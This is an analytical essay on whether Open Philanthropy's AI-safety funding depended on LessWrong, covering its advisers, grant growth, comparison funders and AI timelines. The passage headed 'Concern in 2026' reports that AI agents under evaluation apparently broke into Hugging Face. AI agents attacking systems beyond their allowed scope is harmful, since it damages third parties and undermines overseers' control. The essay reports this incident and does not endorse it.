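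To judge which was more likely, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt listed the kinds of reasoning AI still could not do and looked for possible solutions to each problem. Three more early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. The group found no clear obstacle that would take decades of trial and error, and their combined opinions pointed to a probability of at least 10 percent. Karnofsky wrote that he would have given a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more doubtful.

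This part of the case owed least to Yudkowsky, since it rested on deep learning and on people who worked with it. It was also hard for anyone else to check because the list was unpublished, and Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince readers who didn't share his trust in the people behind it. He described Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". They were early in their careers and did not represent their field. Nine years later, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the estimate had felt very bold at the time, but that some of Open Philanthropy's early views on AI now looked accurate or even too cautious.

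### The people who gave the advice

Seven people did much of the research and advising behind Open Philanthropy's decision.

| Person | Role by 2016 | Earlier ties | What Karnofsky's organization disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Staff | FHI, Giving What We Can | Shared house with Karnofsky (September 2016) |
| Carl Shulman | Adviser | Singularity Institute, FHI, Overcoming Bias | Karnofsky's contact with him since 2007 (September 2016) |
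| Daniel Dewey | Staff | FHI, FLI, MIRI research associate | All three affiliations (May 2016) |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Research analyst | Executive director of MIRI | His past at MIRI (August 2015) |
| Dario Amodei | Technical adviser | GiveWell, effective altruism | Close friendship (May 2016) |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Technical adviser | GiveWell, effective altruism | Close friendship (May 2016) |
| Chris Olah | Technical adviser | GiveWell, effective altruism | Close friendship (May 2016) |

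Everyone in the first four rows came from FHI or Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and all except Beckstead had held some position with MIRI. Muehlhauser wrote Open Philanthropy's reviews of AI forecasts, including the one on whether past researchers had been too optimistic. Open Philanthropy could hardly have avoided such people, because almost nobody else had studied the subject, but they were also the least likely to tell Karnofsky that it wasn't worth pursuing.

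Karnofsky was fairly open about this. He presented Dewey's affiliations as an advantage because they connected Open Philanthropy with the people who had thought most about AI risk. He also listed among his reservations the danger of an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his opinion. The details about Beckstead and Shulman, who had been in touch with him about existential risk the longest, came four months after the announcement.

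It is harder to tell whether Karnofsky would have had the same technical advisers without LessWrong. He met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, and the readers of GiveWell and LessWrong overlapped. But LessWrong did not always lead people to GiveWell. In *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, a former GiveWell employee recalls that friends recommended Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2008 onward, without much effect. The writer was already following GiveWell before starting to read LessWrong in 2010, when someone sent some of its posts on utilitarianism. A GiveWell supporter with an interest in AI might have become Karnofsky's friend and adviser without LessWrong.

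Without the LessWrong community, Karnofsky would probably still have had Beckstead and one or more of his technical friends as advisers. Dewey and Shulman might have reached him through FHI. Muehlhauser is the least likely to have advised him, because he entered the field by joining the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy could have replaced his research skills more easily than his knowledge of the subject.

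### Agreement among friends

Karnofsky trusted effective altruists more once Open Philanthropy's own research had led it to causes they already favored. He wrote on the organization's blog that one of these was AI, which he had previously seen as a strange preoccupation of theirs. If Open Philanthropy had reached the same conclusion independently, this would support both the case for working on AI and the claim that serious funders tend to find the cause.

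When two groups both recommend AI risk as a cause, their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent their judgments were. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that AI risk is an outstanding cause, and a careful group is three times as likely to recommend it if it is outstanding as if it is not. One recommendation raises the probability to 75 percent, and a second, fully independent one raises it to 90 percent. If the second group only repeats the first, the probability stays at 75 percent.

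Open Philanthropy added its own research and judgment to what it had heard. Its staff interviewed computer scientists, made their own case for short timelines and gave misuse of AI more attention than MIRI or FHI had. They also looked for critics and took the critics' silence or weak arguments into account.

However, they did not arrive at the subject independently, and most of their specialists came from the groups whose judgment they were supposed to confirm. Both sides also ranked causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. People who use the same criteria will often agree, and these criteria favor an enormous danger that hardly anyone is working on. A philanthropist who ranked causes by strength of evidence, as GiveWell did with charities, would have had much less reason to choose AI.

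Karnofsky's comparison with other causes was also incomplete. He listed several developments that might transform the world as much as AI, including cheap clean energy, great advances in biology, and atomically precise manufacturing. He did not think most of them much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, but admitted that he had not investigated many of them to his satisfaction. Nobody had spent years urging him to consider clean energy as a source of sudden global change. The agreement is therefore decent evidence that AI risk holds up when a careful funder examines it, but weak evidence that such a funder would have chosen to examine it in 2014.

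### What Moskovitz and Tuna thought

Karnofsky could recommend grants, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had to agree to make them. Their early opinions on AI are much less well documented than his.

Moskovitz invested in AI before he was known for worrying about it. He was an early investor in Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build AI with humanlike intelligence, and Good Ventures led the company's $15 million funding round in August 2012. He presumably believed that advanced AI was possible, though he did not necessarily think it was dangerous.

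Tuna had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute by then. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, she left journalism in 2011 to work on the couple's philanthropy and spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts. Many told her to fund what she was passionate about, but she decided instead to compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which later led her to effective altruism. So the couple's method did not start with LessWrong, and it left them open to AI risk, a cause most donors would have found odd.

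Forbes India traces Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's early focus on AI to their embrace of effective altruism. The first firm evidence of that focus is the 2015 grant to FLI. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. More recently, Tuna compared AI with nuclear power, arguing that better early regulation might have prevented the accidents that led the United States to stop building reactors. Her account, including this comparison, does not depend on Yudkowsky's arguments, but she gave it about a decade after the decision.

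Moskovitz and Tuna sometimes reject their advisers' suggestions. Coefficient Giving explained in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that Good Ventures sometimes turns down AI grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and that some conservative policy groups might not be a good fit for Good Ventures. Since Moskovitz and Tuna had a choice, their openness to AI in 2015 was a separate cause of the funding. With different advisers, they might have financed more AI companies and less safety research.

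### How the grants grew

AI took up a much larger share of Open Philanthropy's time than of its money in 2016. Its largest AI grant that year, about $5.6 million, went to a new research center at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, a professor who did not need LessWrong's endorsement. MIRI, which Karnofsky had declined to support in 2012, received $500,000, less than a tenth as much. Open Philanthropy's giving to all causes was growing quickly. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) expected more than $100 million in grants from that year's investigations, up from less than $20 million a year earlier. The Berkeley and MIRI grants came to about 6 percent of the $100 million.

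No single series covers the following decade. The table's figures up to 2019 are individual grants, so they are minimums. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from an analysis on LessWrong that Longterm Wiki reproduces. They cover technical research but leave out grants for testing AI systems. The figures from 2024 onward come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and include security and training for new researchers.

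| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $1 million | FLI |
| 2016 | About $6 million | Berkeley and MIRI |
| 2017 | $30 million | OpenAI |
| 2019 | $55 million | A policy center at Georgetown University, over five years |
| 2022 | $62.1 million | Technical research, without testing |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | Technical research, without testing |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and training |
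| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and training |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and training |

Recent growth outpaced the early trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the annual total had been rising by about $9 million a year, with large swings, and projected $105 million for 2025. The actual commitment for 2025 was more than three times that. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million.

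In its early years, Open Philanthropy was very large compared with the rest of the field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism that AI safety spending in 2017 totaled about $9 million. That estimate must leave out most of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which alone was more than three times as large. For 2019, 80,000 Hours put effective altruists' spending on AI safety at about $40 million.

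Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding seems to have fallen since then. It estimated that donors worldwide gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 percent. This range is rough because the two estimates may define the field differently. Coefficient wrote only that it and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share".

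### The cost of starting late

Without LessWrong, Open Philanthropy might have started funding AI work in 2019, after several more years of progress in deep learning, or in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The simplest way to measure the loss is to add up the AI grants it actually made before each date.

A start in 2019 would have removed grants in the table worth 1 + 6 + 30 = $37 million. Smaller grants would add to this total but probably not double it, given how few opportunities Karnofsky saw in 2016. A start in 2023 would also have removed the Georgetown grant and the 2022 technical grants, bringing the total to at least 37 + 55 + 62 = $154 million.

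Open Philanthropy had given an estimated $336 million to AI safety by about 2024, or 12 percent of all its grants. Longterm Wiki repeats this figure, but its automated check could not confirm it. Open Philanthropy's own program page later listed more than $370 million, which suggests that the estimate is about right. Subtracting the $43 million for 2023 leaves at most $293 million for the years before 2023.

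These sums are small compared with later funding. Coefficient Giving committed more in August 2026 than the field would have lost if Open Philanthropy had waited until 2023. If the later grants had stayed the same, the field would by now have received most of the same money.

But a late starter might also have grown late. Suppose Open Philanthropy had gone through the same stages as it really did, three years behind. By the end of 2026 it would only just have finished the equivalent of 2023, and would not yet have made the grants of the last three years:

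168 + 351 + 1,000 = $1,519 million

| Start | Only the early grants disappear | Every stage comes later |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | At least $37 million | About $1.5 billion |
| 2023 | $154 million to $293 million | At least $1.6 billion |

The answer probably lies between the two columns. Coefficient Giving attributes its recent urgency largely to rapid progress in AI and the growth of AI companies' revenue, which would also have impressed a newcomer. A newcomer in a hurry could also skip some of the early stages. Coefficient recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, to help him start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

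More money later could not fully make up for a late start, though. Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time, even though some of its grantmakers have worked on these problems for many years. It also needs organizations that can use large grants. It is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which has tracked AI progress since 2022. Berger and Oehlsen describe the early grants as a way to build institutions and train people when nobody knew which policies would help. A funder starting in 2023 would have had plenty of money but fewer organizations able to use large grants.

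So a delay to 2019 would have cost little money directly, but the field could have lost a good deal of experience. To someone who cares mainly about what the field can do in 2026, the lost experience would matter more.

### The fortune and the share

Forbes India puts Moskovitz's fortune at about $11 billion, with another $10 billion in his and his wife's foundation. LessWrong played no part in creating this wealth, so it could have affected only how much of the money went to AI.

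AI grants did not have to take money from malaria nets in 2016, because Open Philanthropy had an annual budget of 5 percent of its available capital and Karnofsky expected to spend well below that. Deciding how much to save for later was harder. In 2015 he had compared future grants with giving cash directly to very poor people, which made GiveWell's best charities look better than saving. By the end of 2016 he tentatively leaned toward saving.

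His rough calculation used four ways in which he might later find something five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. He might, for example, come to value the far future more, or find billions of dollars' worth of good work on AI or pandemics. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one was:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A 34 percent chance of something five times as good as the charities is worth 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as they are, even if the saved money would otherwise do no good. Karnofsky had very low confidence in this and did not let it dictate his grants, since he wanted to divide the money among several views of what matters most. But he credited Beckstead and Shulman with particularly helpful input. They therefore influenced both the choice of AI as a cause and the thinking about how much money to keep available for causes like it.

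AI's share has since grown a lot. In 2026 Coefficient set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, while its AI commitments were on course to pass $1 billion. Global health had still received the largest part of the couple's giving when Forbes India profiled them in late 2025, so AI's lead is recent. That lead is due at least as much to events in AI after 2022 as to what Karnofsky read on blogs.

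More donors are now entering the field. Coefficient's partnerships team advises over 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety, and *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* mentions larger grants from the Navigation Fund of Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Much bigger sums may come from AI companies. Transformer, which Coefficient funds, reports in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, that would have been about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient had given away. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies going public.

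These donors are poor evidence of what would have happened without LessWrong. Several of Anthropic's founders have long-standing ties to effective altruism, and Amodei advised Karnofsky on the 2016 decision. Moskovitz made his fortune independently of the rationalist community, but if rationalist ideas helped create Anthropic, the community influenced the size of these donors' fortunes as well as the share that may go to AI safety.

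## Comparison cases: funders and researchers with little contact with LessWrong

Before 2016, some people outside effective altruism who had money or expertise were also thinking about threats to humanity. Most of them had never taken part in LessWrong, so their choices are some guide to what effective altruists might have done without it. If they were also starting to worry that people might lose control of AI, Open Philanthropy could probably have reached the same concern without LessWrong. But a funder who never read the forum may have had an adviser who did, so each case should be checked for indirect contact.

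### Four funders before 2018

Like Dustin Moskovitz, Jeff Skoll made a fortune in technology. Skoll, the first president of eBay, set up the Skoll Global Threats Fund around 2009 to protect humanity from catastrophes. When the fund announced its first investments, its president, Larry Brilliant, said it had an initial budget of $100 million. It would work on climate change, pandemics, water scarcity, nuclear weapons and conflict in the Middle East.

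According to Devex's *Skoll Global Threats Fund*, the fund defined a global threat as something that could kill or debilitate very large numbers of people and that no country can solve alone. AI could have met that definition. But the fund also expected such threats to become far harder to manage without serious progress in the next five to ten years, and few people in 2010 thought that about AI.

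The fund closed in December 2017 after spending its $100 million. Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017) argues that the fund's remit was nearly impossible because it wanted measurable, visible progress in the near term. The fund ended its Middle East program after a few years for lack of such progress. Research on the value alignment problem would have done even worse by that standard. Karnofsky had also once wanted quick feedback, and relaxed that demand only after reading about the history of philanthropy. Skoll had invested in Tesla alongside Elon Musk in 2006, but nothing suggests that anyone from LessWrong or FHI advised his fund.

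László Szombatfalvy's background was further removed from LessWrong. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he was a professional illusionist who fled Hungary for Sweden in 1956 and became a very successful private investor. In 2012 he gave 500 million Swedish kronor, about $75 million, to create the foundation.

His foundation looks at first like strong evidence that an outsider could discover AI risk. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* listed AI among its risks in February 2015, 15 months before Karnofsky's announcement. The report warned that extremely intelligent machines "could not easily be controlled". It also described extinction as more likely than a smaller disaster, since a machine would turn on people only if it expected to win.

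But Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote the chapter on the twelve risks. Bostrom had started the collaboration, and Beckstead, Ord and Sandberg were among its contributors. Armstrong's notes on AI cite several works by Yudkowsky, other MIRI publications and a LessWrong post on the complexity of human values. Oxford researchers could therefore get AI onto a philanthropist's list by 2015, but they relied on Yudkowsky's arguments to do so.

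Being on the list did not bring AI much money either. In November 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation offered $5 million in prizes for new forms of international decision-making. In its announcement, *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016), the foundation asked entrants to focus on climate change, environmental damage, violent conflict and extreme poverty, and did not mention AI. According to Participedia, people in 122 countries sent more than 2,700 entries, and three finalists received $600,000 each. Szombatfalvy seems to have cared most about how countries make decisions together, whatever the danger.

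The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, went much further in December 2015, when it gave the University of Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes the long-term safety of AI as core to the centre's work, alongside nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

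The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and researchers in Cambridge chose AI as the subject. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) says that these researchers developed the proposal at CSER and a Cambridge humanities center. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the proposal, ran CSER and had worked as a manager at FHI. Bostrom was to lead the Oxford branch and Stuart Russell the Berkeley branch.

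CSER is connected to Yudkowsky through Jaan Tallinn, whose worry about AI came from reading Yudkowsky's essays. Huw Price, the philosopher who became CSER's director, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2013 that he had shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen two years earlier. Tallinn told him that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. The two men then founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had published a book on threats to civilization in 2003, so he might have started a similar center without them, but probably with less emphasis on AI.

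The fourth funder, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (later called an initiative), is the best test of where progress in AI might have led donors who were not focused on existential risk. It started in January 2017 with $27 million. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), Omidyar Network and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and two smaller donors gave $1 million each. The $27 million total was nearly four times the roughly $7 million in major AI grants Open Philanthropy had made by then.

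The donors wanted AI to be fair, accountable and open to public debate. Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab, said one of the most critical challenges was to stop machines from amplifying human biases. The first $7.6 million in grants supported work on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. The announced subjects did not include loss of control. Even the Leverhulme center's grant was for research on interpretability, or how people can understand an AI system's decisions. European data protection law had made that topic urgent.

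Hoffman had probably heard the argument about losing control of AI, because he had worked with Peter Thiel at PayPal and was one of OpenAI's first backers. But the fund's organizers had different contacts. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists five other important contributors to the subject, including the White House and the research institute AI Now. None of the five worked mainly on existential risk.

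| Funder | Money | Main subjects | Loss of control of AI | Contact with Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skoll Global Threats Fund, about 2009 to 2017 | $100 million | Climate, pandemics, water, nuclear weapons, Middle East | No | None known |
| Global Challenges Foundation, from 2012 | About $75 million to start; $5 million prize | Global governance | In a 2015 report, not in the 2016 prize | FHI wrote the chapter |
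| Leverhulme Trust, 2015 | £10 million | Short-term and long-term effects of AI | Yes | CSER, FHI, Tallinn |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, 2017 | $27 million | Fairness, media, justice, vehicles | No | Slight, through Hoffman |

Among the four funders, loss of control appears only where people from FHI or CSER were closely involved. The researchers took the first step in both of those cases. Bostrom initiated the collaboration with the foundation, and the Cambridge group proposed AI to Leverhulme. This counts against the explanation that the funders already cared about loss of control and sought out those institutes because hardly anyone else studied it. Four funders are too few to prove much, but they give little support to the idea that any philanthropist worried about catastrophes would have made AI risk a priority by 2016.

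These cases give more support to the idea that Oxford could have led effective altruism to prioritize AI risk without LessWrong. FHI and CSER reached two funders who did not have many LessWrong readers asking them about AI. But one funder then spent its prize money on something else, and the other made a single grant worth £1 million a year, so neither matched the scale of Open Philanthropy's later commitment.

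### Computer scientists and the same question

AI researchers needed LessWrong less than philanthropists did, because they could see for themselves what their field was trying to build. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, took up the long-term future of AI before LessWrong existed. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the subject in 2008, and the panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, the month LessWrong opened.

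The members reported that August that they were mostly skeptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale, but they recommended research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, to reduce nasty surprises. Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, whom Karnofsky's team interviewed five years later, were both members.

The panel had some contact with the community's ideas. Horvitz told the *New York Times* in 2009 that technologists' visions of the future resonated with people much as the Rapture does. The best known of those visions was the singularity of Ray Kurzweil, who took part in the Singularity Institute's conferences. So the panel was partly responding to ideas that Yudkowsky's allies had helped popularize, and it was not persuaded by them.

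This complicates Karnofsky's conclusion about the experts' silence. Some leading researchers had considered loss of control, at least briefly, and found the concern unconvincing. But they published no detailed refutation, so he was still right that they had no strong hidden argument against it. On their own, the field's leaders did not start a research program on the question in 2009.

In December 2014 Horvitz and his wife Mary endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which is to publish a report every few years for a century. His plan for the study listed loss of control among 18 possible topics. *Superintelligence* had come out five months earlier, so the plan doesn't show what he would have written without the book. The study's first report, in September 2016, was about how AI might affect life in a North American city by 2030, including its transport,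 health care and jobs. The report found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

Stuart Russell is the strongest case of a scientist who came to worry about AI risk largely by himself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, had a short section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. By 2013 he had become convinced that this might be the most important question facing humanity, and he said so that November in a talk at a London art gallery, eight months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He traces the worry to Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning.

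But Russell already knew Yudkowsky's work. The third edition of his textbook, published in 2009, discussed the dangers of AI, mentioned Omohundro's chess machine and referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for more on designing friendly AI. Russell's co-author, Peter Norvig, had spoken at the Singularity Institute's conference in 2007. Russell also joined CSER's advisers in 2013. Armstrong cited this in his chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation as a sign that researchers were becoming more aware of the risk.

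All of these texts would still have existed without LessWrong's readers, so Russell would probably still have reached his conclusion by about 2014. His agreement helped persuade Karnofsky. If Yudkowsky had never written anything, Russell could still have started from Wiener and his own textbook, but he would have had less to build on. He was also unusual, since hundreds of other prominent AI researchers had the same training and evidence in 2013, and very few of them said anything similar.

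### People who changed their minds after 2022

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio seem to support Linch's argument that the facts about AI would have persuaded people even without LessWrong. They did much of the early work on deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun. Neither belonged to the rationalist community, and both became alarmed about AI within months of ChatGPT's release.

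Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. One of his reasons came from his own field. Thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn something different and share it all almost at once, while people pass on what they know slowly, by talking and writing.

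That July, Bengio told the US Senate that he had also revised his estimates. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

Hinton and Bengio had both encountered the argument long before. They signed the open letter that FLI published after the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. That year, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom described a conversation in London in which Hinton told Bostrom that he was not hopeful about how people would use AI, but that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet" to give up. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in Montreal for AI safety research.

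So they are good evidence that progress in AI could persuade people who hadn't been persuaded by arguments. But they cannot show that progress alone would have persuaded someone who had never heard the arguments. They may have recognized the danger in 2023 partly because others had described it to them years earlier.

The same is true of Dylan Matthews, a journalist who attended a conference of effective altruists in 2015 and publicly criticized their interest in AI. henryaj reports in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Matthews has since admitted that he was wrong, and that he had dismissed the idea because it was weird.

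LeCun had the same training as Hinton and Bengio, signed the same letter in 2015 and watched the same systems improve, yet he rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. So even the people best placed to judge the evidence disagreed about it. But it persuaded two of the three award winners, and a movement with thousands of members would very likely have included some people it would also have persuaded.

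#### Joining a field that already existed

Hinton and Bengio had plenty of help from existing organizations. In March 2023 Bengio signed FLI's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, wrote the statement and collected the signatures. When Bengio started a safety laboratory, LawZero, in 2025, its first donors included Tallinn, FLI and Open Philanthropy.

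Governments drew on the same people. In 2024 the United States appointed Paul Christiano, whom henryaj describes as an early effective altruist, as head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Officials who became worried about AI risk in 2023 could therefore hire someone who had worked on it for years.

Without this field, Hinton's resignation would still have been front-page news, but he would have had no prepared statement to sign, and a government that took him seriously would have had far fewer specialists to consult. Effective altruists who started in 2023 would have had the same problem, with no earlier group of effective altruists to join.

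They might also have chosen different work. The donors of 2017 concentrated on bias, the media and self-driving cars, and governments still give a lot of attention to harms that voters can already see. An Australian writing on the EA Forum in 2026 observed that the government's statements about a planned AI safety institute were mostly about deepfake pornography and jobs. Effective altruists care about scale and neglected problems, so they would probably have moved on to catastrophic risks sooner than most. But they would have joined a debate that others had already shaped.

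#### Concern in 2026

By 2026 anyone could find reasons to worry about AI. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) concluded that OpenAI's own agents had likely carried out the attack during an evaluation. This was more alarming than what henryaj had suggested the week of the attack, that the attacker was probably using an openly available or jailbroken model. It is hard to imagine a movement devoted to doing the most good ignoring AI after this incident.

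According to henryaj, the leaders of almost every frontier lab were by then calling for an international agreement to slow or pause development. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had taken their concerns to the United Nations.

However, these leaders' alarm is weak evidence about a world without LessWrong, because several of them had ties to the community or had read Bostrom. Amodei was discussing AI risk with Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011. The public incidents are much better evidence, since an official or a donor could react to them without having read Yudkowsky or Bostrom. On this evidence, progress in AI would almost certainly have been enough to make effective altruism prioritize AI risk by 2026, and probably by 2023, though it was not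 enough for funders in 2016.

### Whether AI would have advanced as fast

All this assumes that AI would have improved on the same schedule without the community. That is doubtful, because people close to the community helped the three laboratories that did most to produce today's systems.

Tallinn and Thiel both invested in DeepMind, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI is harder to measure, but Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks companies like OpenAI may kill everyone. But he also said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously.

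Effective altruists may also have contributed to the technology, and henryaj gives two examples. Christiano and Amodei helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers and turns it from a mimic of internet text into a helpful assistant. Effective altruists were among the first to work out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, and so made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one model. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer for the successor to GPT-2, while many colleagues preferred to go more slowly. Henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

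#### A quiet timeline

A piece of fiction posted on LessWrong in 2025 imagines AI without these influences. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hinton and Russell never worry about AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies still develop deep learning, but they think of language models as dull office software.

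Cloud companies start selling "language parroting systems" in 2021. The models spread through call centers and purchasing departments with little publicity, and companies deal with their mistakes one at a time. Models at the level of GPT-3.5 arrive in 2025, about three years later than in our world. By then chips are cheap and the companies are rich, so development speeds up. By 2028 AI has nearly caught up with the most aggressive forecasts made in our world, and safety becomes urgent when it is probably too late.

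The writer acknowledges that a story is not evidence, but uses this one to challenge the assumption that without Yudkowsky, AI would have come later and people would have used the extra time to make it safe. In the story, nobody uses the extra time because nobody knows there is a problem.

One commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky, AI progress in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was, with less attention to the danger. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and Kurzweil was predicting when computers would overtake people. The commenter thought ambitious programmers would have tried to build general AI without Yudkowsky's encouragement.

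Another suggested that companies selling artificial companions might have rediscovered language models, and that a scandal over users' suicides could have pushed politicians to ask what values the machines had. The same person later decided this was unlikely, because real scandals over chatbots had barely changed how companies behave.

In reply to the first objection, the writer said that technologies do not always advance as soon as they become possible. Companies and governments, for example, neglected solar power for decades. That is a fair point about timing, but the story still removes much more than LessWrong's readers. In it, Bostrom, Hinton and Russell are silent, though all three would have existed without the community and Russell in particular had his own reasons to worry. The story is closer to a history without Yudkowsky's work, and is even more extreme than that.

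#### How many years

The LessWrong comment about the three companies, which Marginal Revolution quoted in 2023, led other users to give numerical estimates of the effect. These estimates are opinions from a forum argument, and none of the users published a calculation.

One person thought that rationalists had brought advanced AI forward by about five years and was very angry about it. Another was surprised that the figure was so low, having assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years. A third put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at about 3 percent. A fourth argued that even if the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start, AGI would arrive less than four years sooner. On this view, demand from video games would have kept making graphics chips faster and cheaper, so researchers who started later could have tried much larger models at once and caught up quickly.

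The fourth argument is the most persuasive, because it gives a reason why the delay would shrink. Other participants also pointed out that Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis would have worked on AI anyway. Most of the evidence that impressed Karnofsky in 2016 would still have existed too. Microsoft made the image-recognition program that outperformed a trained person in 2015, and Hinton's group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough behind it. Without DeepMind, though, Karnofsky would not have had his favorite example, the program that taught itself to play Atari games.

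The effect on ChatGPT could have been larger. A delay of six months to a year would have moved the release of a similar chatbot to 2023, and a delay of five years would have moved it to late 2027. If the five-year estimate is right, the chatbot that some effective altruists needed to persuade them about AI risk would not exist yet.

Slower AI progress would not have made up for their late start. A movement that waited for ChatGPT would have had no time to prepare before its release, whether that came in 2022 or 2027. The extra years would have helped only if someone else, such as Bostrom or Russell, had already persuaded a funder. If Oxford had brought effective altruists to AI risk in 2018 and ChatGPT had come out in late 2027, they would have had more than nine years to prepare, compared with six and a half in reality.
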